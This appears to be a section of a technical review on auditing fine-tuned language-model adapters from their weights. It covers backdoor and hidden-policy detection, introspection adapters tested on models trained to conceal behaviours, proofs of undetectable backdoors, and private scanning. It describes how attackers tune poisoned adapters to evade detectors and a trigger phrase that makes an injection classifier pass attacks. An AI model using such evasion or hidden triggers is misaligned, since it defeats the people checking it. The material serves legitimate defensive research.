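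They then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found all nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly inferred that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. The player actually has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. The first layer of these networks has separate weights for each square of the board, and a person can see much the same layout in a simple heatmap of those weights.

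Their audits of language models went the same way. Astra received the weights as plain text, could not run any code, and had to say which of two models was the bad one:

| Pair | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Clean model and one poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Clean model and one poisoned by later fine-tuning | 7 of 10 |
| Harmless adapter and one that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
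| Harmless adapter and one with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

A score of seven out of ten could be luck, and the results for backdoored adapters are what guessing would produce. Even when Astra chose correctly, it never found a trigger or described what the malicious model did. It concluded that one poisoned model had learned to stop writing early, but that model wrote gibberish after a keyword.

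Choosing between two models is also easier than judging one on its own, which is an inspector's job. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a frontier model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. It picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when judging models one at a time. It often found the changed output but did not call it a backdoor. For a submitter worried about confidentiality, finding that output counts as a leak even though the detection failed.

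A language model can also be trained to read weights. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to answer fixed questions about tiny transformers, such as whether a network has inactive units. Its training included no backdoored networks, but its answers separated them from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.93 for one standard attack and 0.81 across four kinds. At a setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. The answers indicate anomalies but do not state a rule. The networks had about 2,000 weights, and Kabra and colleagues consider their method of inputting weights impractical beyond a few million. A rank-16 adapter for the attention matrices of Llama-3.2-3B has nine million. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) also points out that the success of a specially trained model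 tells us little about general-purpose models.

### Getting a model to describe its own changes

A more direct option, if an inspector may run the model, is to ask it what it learned. Models answer this question unreliably, so *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter to improve the answers. The researchers start with thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known property, such as a fondness for basketball. They attach the same new adapter to each fine-tune in turn, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust only that adapter until the answers are right. An inspector can then attach it to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base model and ask the same question. The method needs none of the owner's data, but it isn't weight-only, because the fine-tuned model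 has to run.

In the main test, each model brought up a secret topic only when a message began with a code, such as "Your SEP code is 432". Goel and colleagues trained the method on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For the four-billion-weight version of Qwen3, the method averaged 4.76 without being given the code, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the question and 1.38 for guessing the topic from 20 ordinary conversations. It worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character that had never occurred in training. It also worked on adapters of higher rank and, less consistently, on full fine-tunes.

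The method failed when the question changed. An adapter that could name hidden topics scored only 1.25 when asked to summarise news stories that a model had learned, and one trained on the news task did just as poorly on topics. The method also failed to find the trigger, with 0 correct answers out of 100 on each of five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that triggers are harder to report because the model would have to work backwards through the circuit that recognises them, whereas to report a behaviour it only has to set off a version of that behaviour.

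A hidden fondness for basketball is closer to a topic than to a business rule, but *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours more like real policies. It used a much larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and hundreds of fine-tunes with varied habits, such as always choosing the cheapest home or adding mistakes only when asked to fix spelling. It then tested its adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have concerning behaviours, including a covert loyalty to one country, and have learned not to admit to them. An investigating agent using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% using the next best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess was enough. On its own, the adapter correctly described the behaviour at least occasionally for 50 of the 56 models.

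The adapter recovered larger policies only in part. One model had learned 52 habits that all served to score well with the system that graded its training. The adapter got it to report 16 of them, but never the aim they had in common. Shenoy and colleagues also report many false alarms, in which a model describes habits that it doesn't have and that come from the adapter's training examples. A competitor could not trust any single answer, but could often check it easily by running the model. Most of the work is in building the adapter, which can then be used on many fine-tunes of the same base model. Companies that build on a popular base model are therefore more exposed than those that use an obscure one.

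Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* that deliberately planted behaviours are an easier test than the side effects auditors often look for, because in earlier work the training data taught exactly the behaviour the model later had to report. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and measured how each one's responses to harmful requests differed from its base model's. They then trained adapters to report those shifts, and the reporting generalised to new models and new categories of harm. For confidentiality, the easier test is the relevant one, because an owner normally trains a private policy on purpose. But a commercial model will have learned many things at once, and Goel and colleagues expect such mixtures to be harder to describe.

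### Finding where a policy applies

Most of these experiments used rules that the researchers had planted. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also tests two models that companies had released, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for signs of political censorship. The method records the suspect model's activations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts, then fine-tunes a public model to reproduce them. Ordinary prompts seldom trigger a hidden rule, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the rule. The method then runs both models on 518 groups of test prompts and flags the groups on which their activations differ most for investigation.

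On Qwen2.5, prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China scored 5.0 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. On DeepSeek the figure was only 0.9, and no relevant group ranked in the top ten. Planted backdoors scored between 7 and 205 on the same measure, so the censorship signal is modest at best. A comparison between Llama 2 and its chat version did not show the effect, which suggests that it comes from how the Chinese models were trained after the base stage but does not establish that anyone intended it.

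The result is a ranking of subjects. It could direct an inspector to Chinese politics without revealing whether the model refuses, changes the subject or repeats an official line. The weight page, by contrast, can show what a model does but not when it does it. An inspector with a working copy of the model could use both, or could just ask the model about the top-ranked subjects.

### Topics are easier to read than policies

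Swadha and colleagues measured most directly the difference between identifying an adapter's topic and recovering its policy. Using only the weights, their program matched each of 37 adapters to the right skill document from a list of 237. This identifies the subject if the inspector already has the document. They then trained several programs to write the document from the weights, and the adapter contributed about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens of text. Just identifying which of the 11,000 training skills an adapter holds would take about 13 bits. Another program recovered 22% of the key instructions by looking up similar ones in other people's documents, so it would be of little use for a private rule that no other document contains.

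Running the adapter raised the share to between 39% and 44%, but only for adapters whose training had stored the document's text. A company is more likely to train on examples of the behaviour it wants. The same programs recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from adapters trained that way. Those adapters had still learned much of the content, since attaching one gave about half the improvement that the full document gave.

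An agent that experimented with the models did far better. Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters to play a text-based household game, each with one pointless habit. One checked the inventory just before the winning move, and the other looked around after first picking something up. A Claude model could run the base and adapted models on the same game and compare their behavior. It stated the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated a wrong one. Agents that saw only the base model, or only recordings of expert play, never found either habit.

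The adapted models showed these habits in 87% and 85% of games, so the agent was bound to come across them. A policy that applies only to one customer's name, or only after a secret phrase, might not come up in any session. People who analyze weights have found the condition the hardest part of a policy to recover, although Bulut cites one recent method that finds a token of the trigger phrase. For now, an owner who allows only weight analysis should expect to reveal an adapter's subject and perhaps some of its characteristic words. If the model is a full fine-tune, the analysis can occasionally also reveal a simple substitution rule. An owner who lets the inspector run the model alongside its base should assume that the inspector will find any policy customers meet in everyday use.

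## How screening from weights alone detects backdoors

An inspector who only has to decide whether an adapter is safe doesn't need to describe its policy, and a few statistics of the weights may be enough. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a detector of this kind for public model hubs. They reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, with one trigger and one response, so learning it should concentrate much of the update in a single strong component, whereas ordinary fine-tuning teaches many things at once and should spread the update more evenly.

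### From an adapter to 20 numbers

The detector examines one layer, the 21st, and the four attention matrices in it (query, key, value and output). For each matrix it uses the same QR shortcut as W2T, which reduces a rank-16 update to the 16 by 16 core $R_B R_A^{\top}$ without changing the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_{16}$. The detector then computes five statistics:

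- the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, which is the strength of the strongest component
- the Frobenius norm, $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, which is the overall size of the update
- the energy share, $E = \sigma_1 / \sum_i \sigma_i$, which is the strongest component's part of the total
- the spectral entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, which is high when the components are about equally strong
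- the kurtosis, $K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^4 / s^4$, where the $x_j$ are the n entries of the matrix, μ is their mean and s their standard deviation; it is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest

If an update has singular values of 3, 3, 3 and 3, its energy share is 25% and its entropy is 1.39. If the values are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the total is the same, but the energy share rises to 75% and the entropy falls to 0.84. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect the second pattern from a backdoor.

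Four matrices with five statistics each give 20 numbers. The detector rescales each one by subtracting its average over a set of reference adapters and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression then turns the rescaled numbers z into a probability that the adapter is backdoored:

$$P(\text{backdoored} \mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} z + b)}}.$$

The weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to adapters known to be clean or poisoned. If the scores of clean and poisoned adapters do not overlap on a validation set, the threshold goes a quarter of the way up the gap between them. Otherwise, it goes where the share of backdoors caught exceeds the false-alarm rate by the most.

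An earlier version of the detector added the four updates together and computed only five numbers from the sum. The updates cannot be added for Llama-3.2-3B, the model in the experiment, because its key and value matrices have a different shape from the other two. Keeping the updates separate avoids this problem and also helps because the most informative statistic differs between base models.

### A perfect score on familiar attacks

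Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the 20-number version on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. For each family, they calibrated a detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 100 others. The benign adapters were trained on standard datasets of instructions, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The trigger in each poisoned adapter was either a rare token or a particular phrase or pattern. The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly in each family. The five-number version had reached 97% accuracy on Llama, with one false alarm among 50 benign adapters and two misses among 50 poisoned ones.

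Even with no errors on a hundred adapters, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. The more serious limitation is that the test adapters were made with the same recipes and the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration adapters. None of the simulated attackers tried to evade the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could train the adapter to spread the malicious update over more components or matrices, though this might make the backdoor less reliable. An attacker might also keep the backdoor out of layer 21. The researchers chose that layer because the two classes were easiest to separate there, with a combined score of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 at layer 9.

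Each base model also needs its own calibration. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics more than the presence of a backdoor did. Poisoning shifted the statistics in a consistent direction within each model family, but the poisoned adapters from all three families did not cluster together.

The benign adapters also leave open whether the detector responds to backdoors or to any phrase learned in training. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in a backdoored model, so it had found a phrase the model had learned to recognise rather than a backdoor. A detector calibrated without such controls might flag a harmless adapter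 because the adapter's training data repeat a fixed phrase, such as a legal disclaimer.

### Looking for the payload

A score does not show what the backdoor does, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues checked whether its payload, the words it makes the model write, appears in the weights. They took the strongest output direction of the layer-21 output matrix in Llama adapters, scored it against the vocabulary, much as Bulut's weight page does, and looked for "HACK" and its variants among the top 20 tokens. If none appeared, they recorded a rank of 21.

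| Share of training examples poisoned | Average rank of the first payload word |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

At 5%, the payload was usually near the top of the list, but at 1% it was nearly always absent. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an inspector would have to notice it among 20 candidates without knowing it in advance. This check also needs the direction itself, which is not among the 20 numbers, so a detector could give a correct warning without showing what the adapter had learned to write.

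### Attacks that were not in the training set

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to detect backdoored adapters, used far more of the weights. It trained a neural network to distinguish benign from backdoored adapters using PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters of both types. The network takes the full query and value updates of every layer as input, which for Llama-2-7B means more than a billion numbers per adapter. When trained and tested on the same kind of attack and base model, it was 98% to 100% accurate in almost every case.

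PADBench includes four attacks on adapters that sort news articles by subject. The trigger is a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a film, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical style of writing. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on one attack at a time and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 pairings, its accuracy was only 50% to 64%, and guessing gives 50%. The detector often still ranked poisoned adapters above clean ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.97 in those pairings, but the threshold set on the training attack was wrong for the new one. An inspector facing an unknown attack would not have the labelled examples needed to correct the threshold. Training on three attacks at once, with a method that pulls adapters of the same class together, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

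Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, argue that detecting unseen attacks should be the main test, because a real inspector does not know what an attacker has done. Their detector uses more numbers than the spectral detector's handful but fewer than PEFTGuard's billion. In each layer, it splits the query update, the value update and their sum by attention head (the parallel units of an attention layer), then computes 16 statistics of the singular values for each piece. For Llama-2-7B that gives 49,152 numbers per adapter, which again go into a logistic regression.

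On attacks like those in its training set, Z-PEFT had an AUROC of 0.9986. Pitzalis and colleagues then left out one of the four news attacks, trained on the other three and tested on the missing one. They compared Z-PEFT with PEFTGuard and with the five-number version of the spectral detector:

| Unseen trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Spectral detector (five numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
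| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The spectral detector did no better than guessing on average. It scored just 0.45 on the rare-word attack even when it had trained on that attack, so unfamiliar attacks were not the only reason. These adapters had a different base model and often a much higher rank than those the detector was designed for, and they changed only the query and value matrices. The result therefore does not predict how the 20-number version would perform, but it does show that a score of 97% on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

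Z-PEFT's lead over PEFTGuard is less certain. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours, and Sun and colleagues had reported AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on the same four attacks with their more elaborate training method. However, Z-PEFT is much faster to train, taking only half an hour.

Both detectors failed on AdaLoRA adapters when their training sets contained none. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Z-PEFT scored 0.263 and PEFTGuard 0.000, meaning PEFTGuard rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Both scored perfectly once AdaLoRA adapters were added to the training set. Z-PEFT also dropped to 0.635 on an attack missing from its training set, in which the trigger word "SolidGoldMagikarp" makes the model write toxic answers.

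Of these three groups, only Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to evade the detector. They assumed the attacker could train a copy of the detector on the public collection and adjust an adapter's weights until the copy no longer flagged it. Random noise did not help adapters escape detection, but targeted changes did. In one setting, 65% of the altered adapters escaped the real detector, while the backdoor still worked 79% of the time and accuracy on normal inputs did not fall. With stronger changes, every adapter escaped, but the backdoor worked less than half the time. Sun and colleagues emphasise this loss as evidence that the detector is robust, but an attacker who can upload many adapters may well accept a backdoor that works 79% of the time.

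### A detector tied to its base model

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* allows a direct comparison between a weight-only method and one that runs the model. The study trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs containing instructions meant to hijack a language model. The backdoor makes the adapter classify an attack as harmless if the text begins "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 25 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work every time, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95%. The adapter reacted to the token "RFC" rather than to citations in general. References to any RFC triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, but similar references to other standards did so only 17% of the time.

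The weight-only method in this study measures the size of each update, adjusted for the dimensions d and k of the matrix:

$$f = \frac{\lVert BA \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d\,k}}.$$

It computes f for all 196 matrices that the adapter changes and takes the standard deviation. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, the standard deviation perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones. The AUROC fell to about 0.65 on the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen and to 0.56 on Llama 3.2 1B. Poisoning still had an effect on the larger Qwen model, but the effect was smaller than the differences between clean adapters trained from different random starting values. The average of f did separate the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only six of them, and an inspector would have needed labelled examples to know whether to use the average or the standard deviation.

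The threshold also depended on rank. The threshold set at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An adapter's configuration file gives its rank, so an inspector can use a threshold set for that rank, but needs reference adapters for each rank.

The behavioural method puts about 20 short phrases in front of test prompts and measures how often each phrase changes the adapter's verdict. The threshold set on the smaller Qwen model worked unchanged on the larger one and on Llama, although these checks covered only a handful of adapters. The method's weakness is that it depends on the choice of phrases. When they included no RFC reference, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms, but it missed six that the weight statistic caught. Using both methods is therefore worthwhile on a base model for which the weight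 statistic has been calibrated.

The study's results also cast doubt on the reasoning behind the spectral detector. Measures of how far a single component dominates an update identified poisoned adapters at close to chance. The poisoned adapters had somewhat larger updates across many matrices, especially in the MLPs. When the researcher replaced the outputs of one type of MLP matrix in a few layers of a poisoned adapter with those of a clean one, the backdoor's success rate dropped from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in the attention value matrices never brought it below 47%. A detector that examines only attention may therefore miss the matrices that matter most when an adapter changes both. The study's conclusion that the single-component hypothesis is "decisively rejected" goes too far, because low entropy in the MLP updates was still a fairly good sign of poisoning, with an AUROC of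 0.92.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conclusions about weight analysis from a much larger programme, several years of backdoor research funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models for which reference sets existed, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, was arguably the most successful approach, but it requires far more computation. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods of either kind inadequate for today's large language models.

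### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Better statistics and larger training sets may fix some of these failures, but every detector has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could then sell this service to applicants.

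Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two levels of secrecy for backdoors. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody who can only query the model can find an input on which its output differs from the honest version's. They show how to add such a backdoor to any classifier by using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

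White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the inspector has all the weights and the training data. Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every test D that a computer can run in a reasonable time,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\bigr| \approx 0.$$

Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors for two simple types of network such that no feasible test flags the backdoored models noticeably more often than honest ones. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from. These numbers contain a hidden pattern, and distinguishing them from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The researchers note that spectral methods would also fail against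 these backdoors.

Both of those networks are shallow. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to a class of deep networks and strengthens it, since even unlimited computing power would give an inspector almost no advantage. The attacker knows a secret pattern that, when added to any input, changes the input greatly but the network's output very little. Honest networks of this class also contain such patterns, but nobody can find them efficiently. The attacker knows one in advance because of how they chose the first layer, and the resulting weights look almost exactly like honest ones.

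These proofs rule out a general guarantee that an inspector with full access to the weights can find every backdoor in every kind of model. They do not show that the poisoned adapters on a model hub are undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues require a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink their inputs. Neither condition describes a LoRA adapter on a language model. They cite an earlier construction that covers language models, but it depends on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

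Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead, by having the trainer prove that it ran an agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose. This could work for a firm that only supplies computing power. It is much harder if the customer is paying for the firm's expertise, because there is no agreed procedure to check. Another possibility is to weaken any backdoor without first detecting it.

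### What an owner receives in return for the weights

A clean result from this kind of screening means only that the adapter does not resemble the poisoned adapters the inspector used to calibrate the detector. This offers some protection against a careless attacker, or against someone who poisons a supplier's training data with a well-known method. It offers much less to a customer who suspects the supplier itself, because the supplier can read the published papers and test its adapter against a copy of the detector before submitting it.

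False alarms also matter to an honest owner. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 is backdoored and a detector has the error rates of the five-number version, catching 96% of backdoors and flagging 2% of clean adapters. Among 10,000 adapters, it would catch about 10 backdoors and flag about 200 clean adapters, so roughly 19 of every 20 warnings would be wrong. Investigating a warning usually means running the adapter, so the screener may then ask for much wider access from an owner who agreed only to a weight scan.

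The owner can find out in advance whether the scan is likely to be informative by asking the inspector whether it has calibrated the detector on the same base model, rank and training method, and how often the detector flags clean adapters trained on comparable data. The inspector should also have results for attacks that were missing from the detector's training set. If the inspector has none of this evidence, the owner has good reason to offer behavioural tests first.

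Even an inspector with a well-calibrated detector may not need the whole file. The spectral detector's classifier uses 20 numbers calculated from an adapter that may hold nine million. The owner could calculate those 20 on its own computer, but the inspector would then need some assurance that they came from the adapter the owner actually supplies.

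## Whether using no private user data limits the exposure

Screening a model without private user data does not protect the model file or the facts trained into it. It does not fully protect users either, because the weights can carry traces of their records. An inspector may still reassure a submitter that its method uses no such data, which is usually true of weight-only detectors.

### What the statement covers

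Han and colleagues report that they developed W2T, a classifier that predicts an adapter's properties from its weights, with public datasets, public models and openly available training methods, and used no private user data. This describes their own experiments, and a company that later runs W2T on someone else's adapter may be analysing weights trained on customer records. Han and colleagues do not offer the statement as a reassurance to adapter owners. They see the main risk as people using the analysis to profile, filter and attribute other people's adapters on a large scale.

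The spectral detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also needs no records from the submitter, but it needs reference adapters for every family of base models. The researchers trained their benign reference adapters on eight public datasets and their benign test adapters on four of those eight, so they did not measure how often the detector would flag a clean adapter trained on other data, such as insurance claims. An inspector who wants to measure this might ask the owner for a few clean adapters to calibrate on, so the owner could have to share more weights even though the method needs no user data.

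### Traces of records that nobody sent

An inspector who has the weights can look for traces of the training data in them. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) considers an attacker who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and knows some details of the training, such as the number of steps. The attacker tries to find other data that would fine-tune the model equally well, rather than recover the original texts. An inspector who receives an adapter for a public base model has both sets of weights. The owner can withhold the training details, although the inspector could try common settings. A good substitute for the training set would be valuable to a competitor even if it contained none of the owner's customer records.

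Users face a different risk, membership inference, which requires running the model. A weight-only scan does not run the model, but that protects users only if the inspector cannot run it either. Anyone who has the adapter and its public base can run them after the scan.

### What each arrangement exposes

The exposure depends mainly on who holds the file:

| Arrangement | User data | Working file | Encoded facts |
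|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector receives the file | No records change hands, but the inspector can test for particular records and look for memorised passages | Fully exposed | Anything that analysing or running the model can reveal |
| The inspector's scanner runs at the owner's site | Traces stay at the site unless the scanner reports them | Stays with the owner, if the scanner cannot send it out | Whatever the scanner's report contains |
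| The inspector receives only summary numbers | Too little information to hold more than a scrap of text | Stays with the owner | Possibly the size of the training set, the adapter's quality and a match to a known dataset |

With a data-free method, the owner sends no user records in any of the three arrangements. The other entries in the table stay the same.

### Scanning at the owner's site

Security companies already sell scanners that run where the model is stored. HiddenLayer's *Hybrid and Disconnected Modes* describes two versions. In hybrid mode, the scanner runs on the customer's own computers or cloud account and sends only the results to HiddenLayer. In disconnected mode, the results stay with the customer too. Palo Alto Networks' *Local Scan AI Models Directly from Cloud Storages* describes a similar tool, which reads models from the customer's private storage with the customer's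 existing credentials and cleans up its temporary files afterwards. Palo Alto Networks recommends it for proprietary models and for organisations whose rules don't allow model files to leave their infrastructure.

An owner still has to trust the scanner, because a program that can read the weights could also send them somewhere. In disconnected mode, the scanner does not need to contact HiddenLayer, so the owner can block its network access altogether. The owner should also find out what "results" means in hybrid mode. A pass or fail reveals very little, but a report like Bulut's weight page could list words from a private rule.

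These products suit a company that scans models for its own benefit. They work less well when the owner has to convince a customer, who sees only a report and must trust that the owner ran the real scanner on the right file. Local scanning also gives the owner a copy of the detector, so a dishonest supplier could adjust a poisoned adapter until it passed. Unlike the attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the supplier would not have to train the copy first.

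### Sending only the relevant part

Some scanners need outside help with part of the analysis, but the owner can limit what leaves the site. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for malicious code in pickle files. The scanner follows a file's loading instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and records what they would do. A language model then reads the record and judges whether the file only rebuilds a model or does something harmful.

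By default, this language model runs on another company's servers. DITTO therefore sends only the steps that involve unfamiliar or risky functions and the earlier steps they depend on. This shrinks the record from 707 KB to 96 KB on average. For one malicious file, DITTO kept 2 of 258 steps.

Sending less also improved the results. When Qin and colleagues sent the full record, the number of false alarms among 959 harmless models rose from 7 to 50. The scanner caught every malicious file it managed to analyse in both cases. An owner can sometimes disclose less without getting a worse inspection, since irrelevant material can confuse the inspector.

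The selected steps can still reveal details of a model, such as which types of layer one weather-forecasting model uses. Qin and colleagues advise people who scan sensitive models to check how the language model's provider handles data. The default language model has openly available weights, so an owner with enough hardware could run it locally instead. DITTO checks only for malicious code, but weight analysis can similarly send a few statistics instead of the matrices.

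### How much 20 numbers can reveal

A message of n bits can take at most $2^n$ different values, so its reader cannot learn more than n bits from its contents. At 32 bits each, the spectral detector's 20 numbers come to

$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bits},$$

or 80 bytes, about as much as one line of plain text. The four updates in the layer that the detector examines contain 327,680 numbers at rank 16. At 16 bits each, that is 5.2 million bits, 8,192 times as much, and the adapter has 27 more layers. Nobody could rebuild a working adapter from the 20 numbers.

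*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) measures disclosure in the same way for a different problem. Several companies apply the same published rule, such as a limit on the voltage of transistors in spacecraft, and each has private test results showing that the rule is wrong for some of that company's parts. They want to share corrections without sharing the results. Each company chooses its correction from a fixed menu, so the number of bits the others learn is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. One menu in the experiments had 151 entries, so a single choice from it reveals no more than 7.3 bits.

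O'Hare notes that this limit does not cover timing, because a competitor may learn something from when a correction arrives. The same is true of screening. An owner who submits every new version discloses up to another 640 bits each time, and the submission dates show how often the owner retrains.

The limit also protects the file much better than it protects facts about the file. The answer to a yes-or-no question fits in one bit, however valuable the answer is. Matching an adapter to one of 18 public datasets, as Rane did, requires only about four bits. At full precision, the detector's 20 numbers are also a fingerprint. Someone who later obtains a copy of the adapter can recalculate them and confirm that it is the one the owner submitted.

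When Putterman and colleagues gave a classifier only the singular values of language adapters, its predictions explained 98.3% of the variation in the adapters' scores on a science test. Their best classifier, which also used the directions, did only slightly better. The singular values were little help in identifying the sources of the training data, which the classifier got right 55.1% of the time. An owner who sends singular values may therefore be revealing to a competitor how good the adapter is.

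The size of the training set may leak too. Salama and colleagues could estimate it correctly for image adapters about 80% of the time using reference adapters made from a single collection of images, so an inspector would not need a large library to try this. However, both studies used singular values from every adapted layer. The spectral detector's 20 numbers come from only one layer, and neither study measured how much they would reveal.

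An owner can disclose even less by rounding the numbers. At 8 bits each, they total 160 bits, although the detector might become less accurate. If the inspector publishes its formula, the owner could calculate the score and send only the one-bit verdict, but the inspector would then have almost nothing to check.

These limits apply only if the inspector never holds the file. An inspector who receives the whole adapter has received 147 million bits, even if they promise to calculate only 20 numbers from it.

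### Hiding the adapter behind a mask

An inspector may prefer to calculate its own statistics instead of accepting the owner's. *Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a technique that could allow this. It is designed to let several organisations compute the SVD of their combined data without showing the data to each other or to the company doing the computation. Each organisation disguises its data with secret random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without stretching it.

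They chose masks over encryption for speed. They estimate that computing on encrypted numbers would take more than 15 years for a matrix of 100 million entries. Their masking method processed 50 billion entries in 16.3 hours.

Chai and colleagues masked tables of data, such as film ratings, and did not apply the technique to adapters. The extension to adapters that follows is an inference from their theorem, not a tested protocol. Suppose the owner chooses two secret orthogonal matrices, Q and R, and sends $Q\Delta W R^{\top}$ instead of ΔW. Writing ΔW as its SVD, $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, gives

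$$Q\Delta W R^{\top} = (QU)\,\Sigma\,(RV)^{\top}.$$

The columns of QU and RV are still perpendicular and of length one, so the right-hand side is the SVD of the masked update, with the same strengths, Σ. The owner need not compute the full matrix, because masking the two thin matrices separately, as QB and $AR^{\top}$, gives the same product in a file of the same size.

The masked adapter no longer does its job, because it looks for the wrong input patterns and adds the wrong output patterns. A small example shows both effects. Let Q be a rotation by 45 degrees, and let R leave everything as it is:

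$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q\Delta W\approx\begin{pmatrix}2.12&-0.71\\2.12&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 0), the original update adds (3, 0) to the layer's output, and the masked one adds (2.12, 2.12). The detector's statistics hardly notice the difference:

| Statistic | Original | Masked |
|---|---|---|
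| Largest singular value | 3 | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Energy share | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis | 2.00 | 1.63 |

Kurtosis changes because it depends on the individual entries, which the rotation mixes. The other four statistics depend only on the singular values, so the rotation leaves 16 of the detector's 20 numbers unchanged.

Losing kurtosis would matter most for Llama adapters. Kurtosis alone, averaged over the four attention matrices, separated benign from poisoned Llama adapters with an AUROC of 0.979, while the next best statistic reached 0.800. On Qwen and Gemma, at least one of the remaining statistics did as well as kurtosis or better. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not report how the full detector performs without kurtosis.

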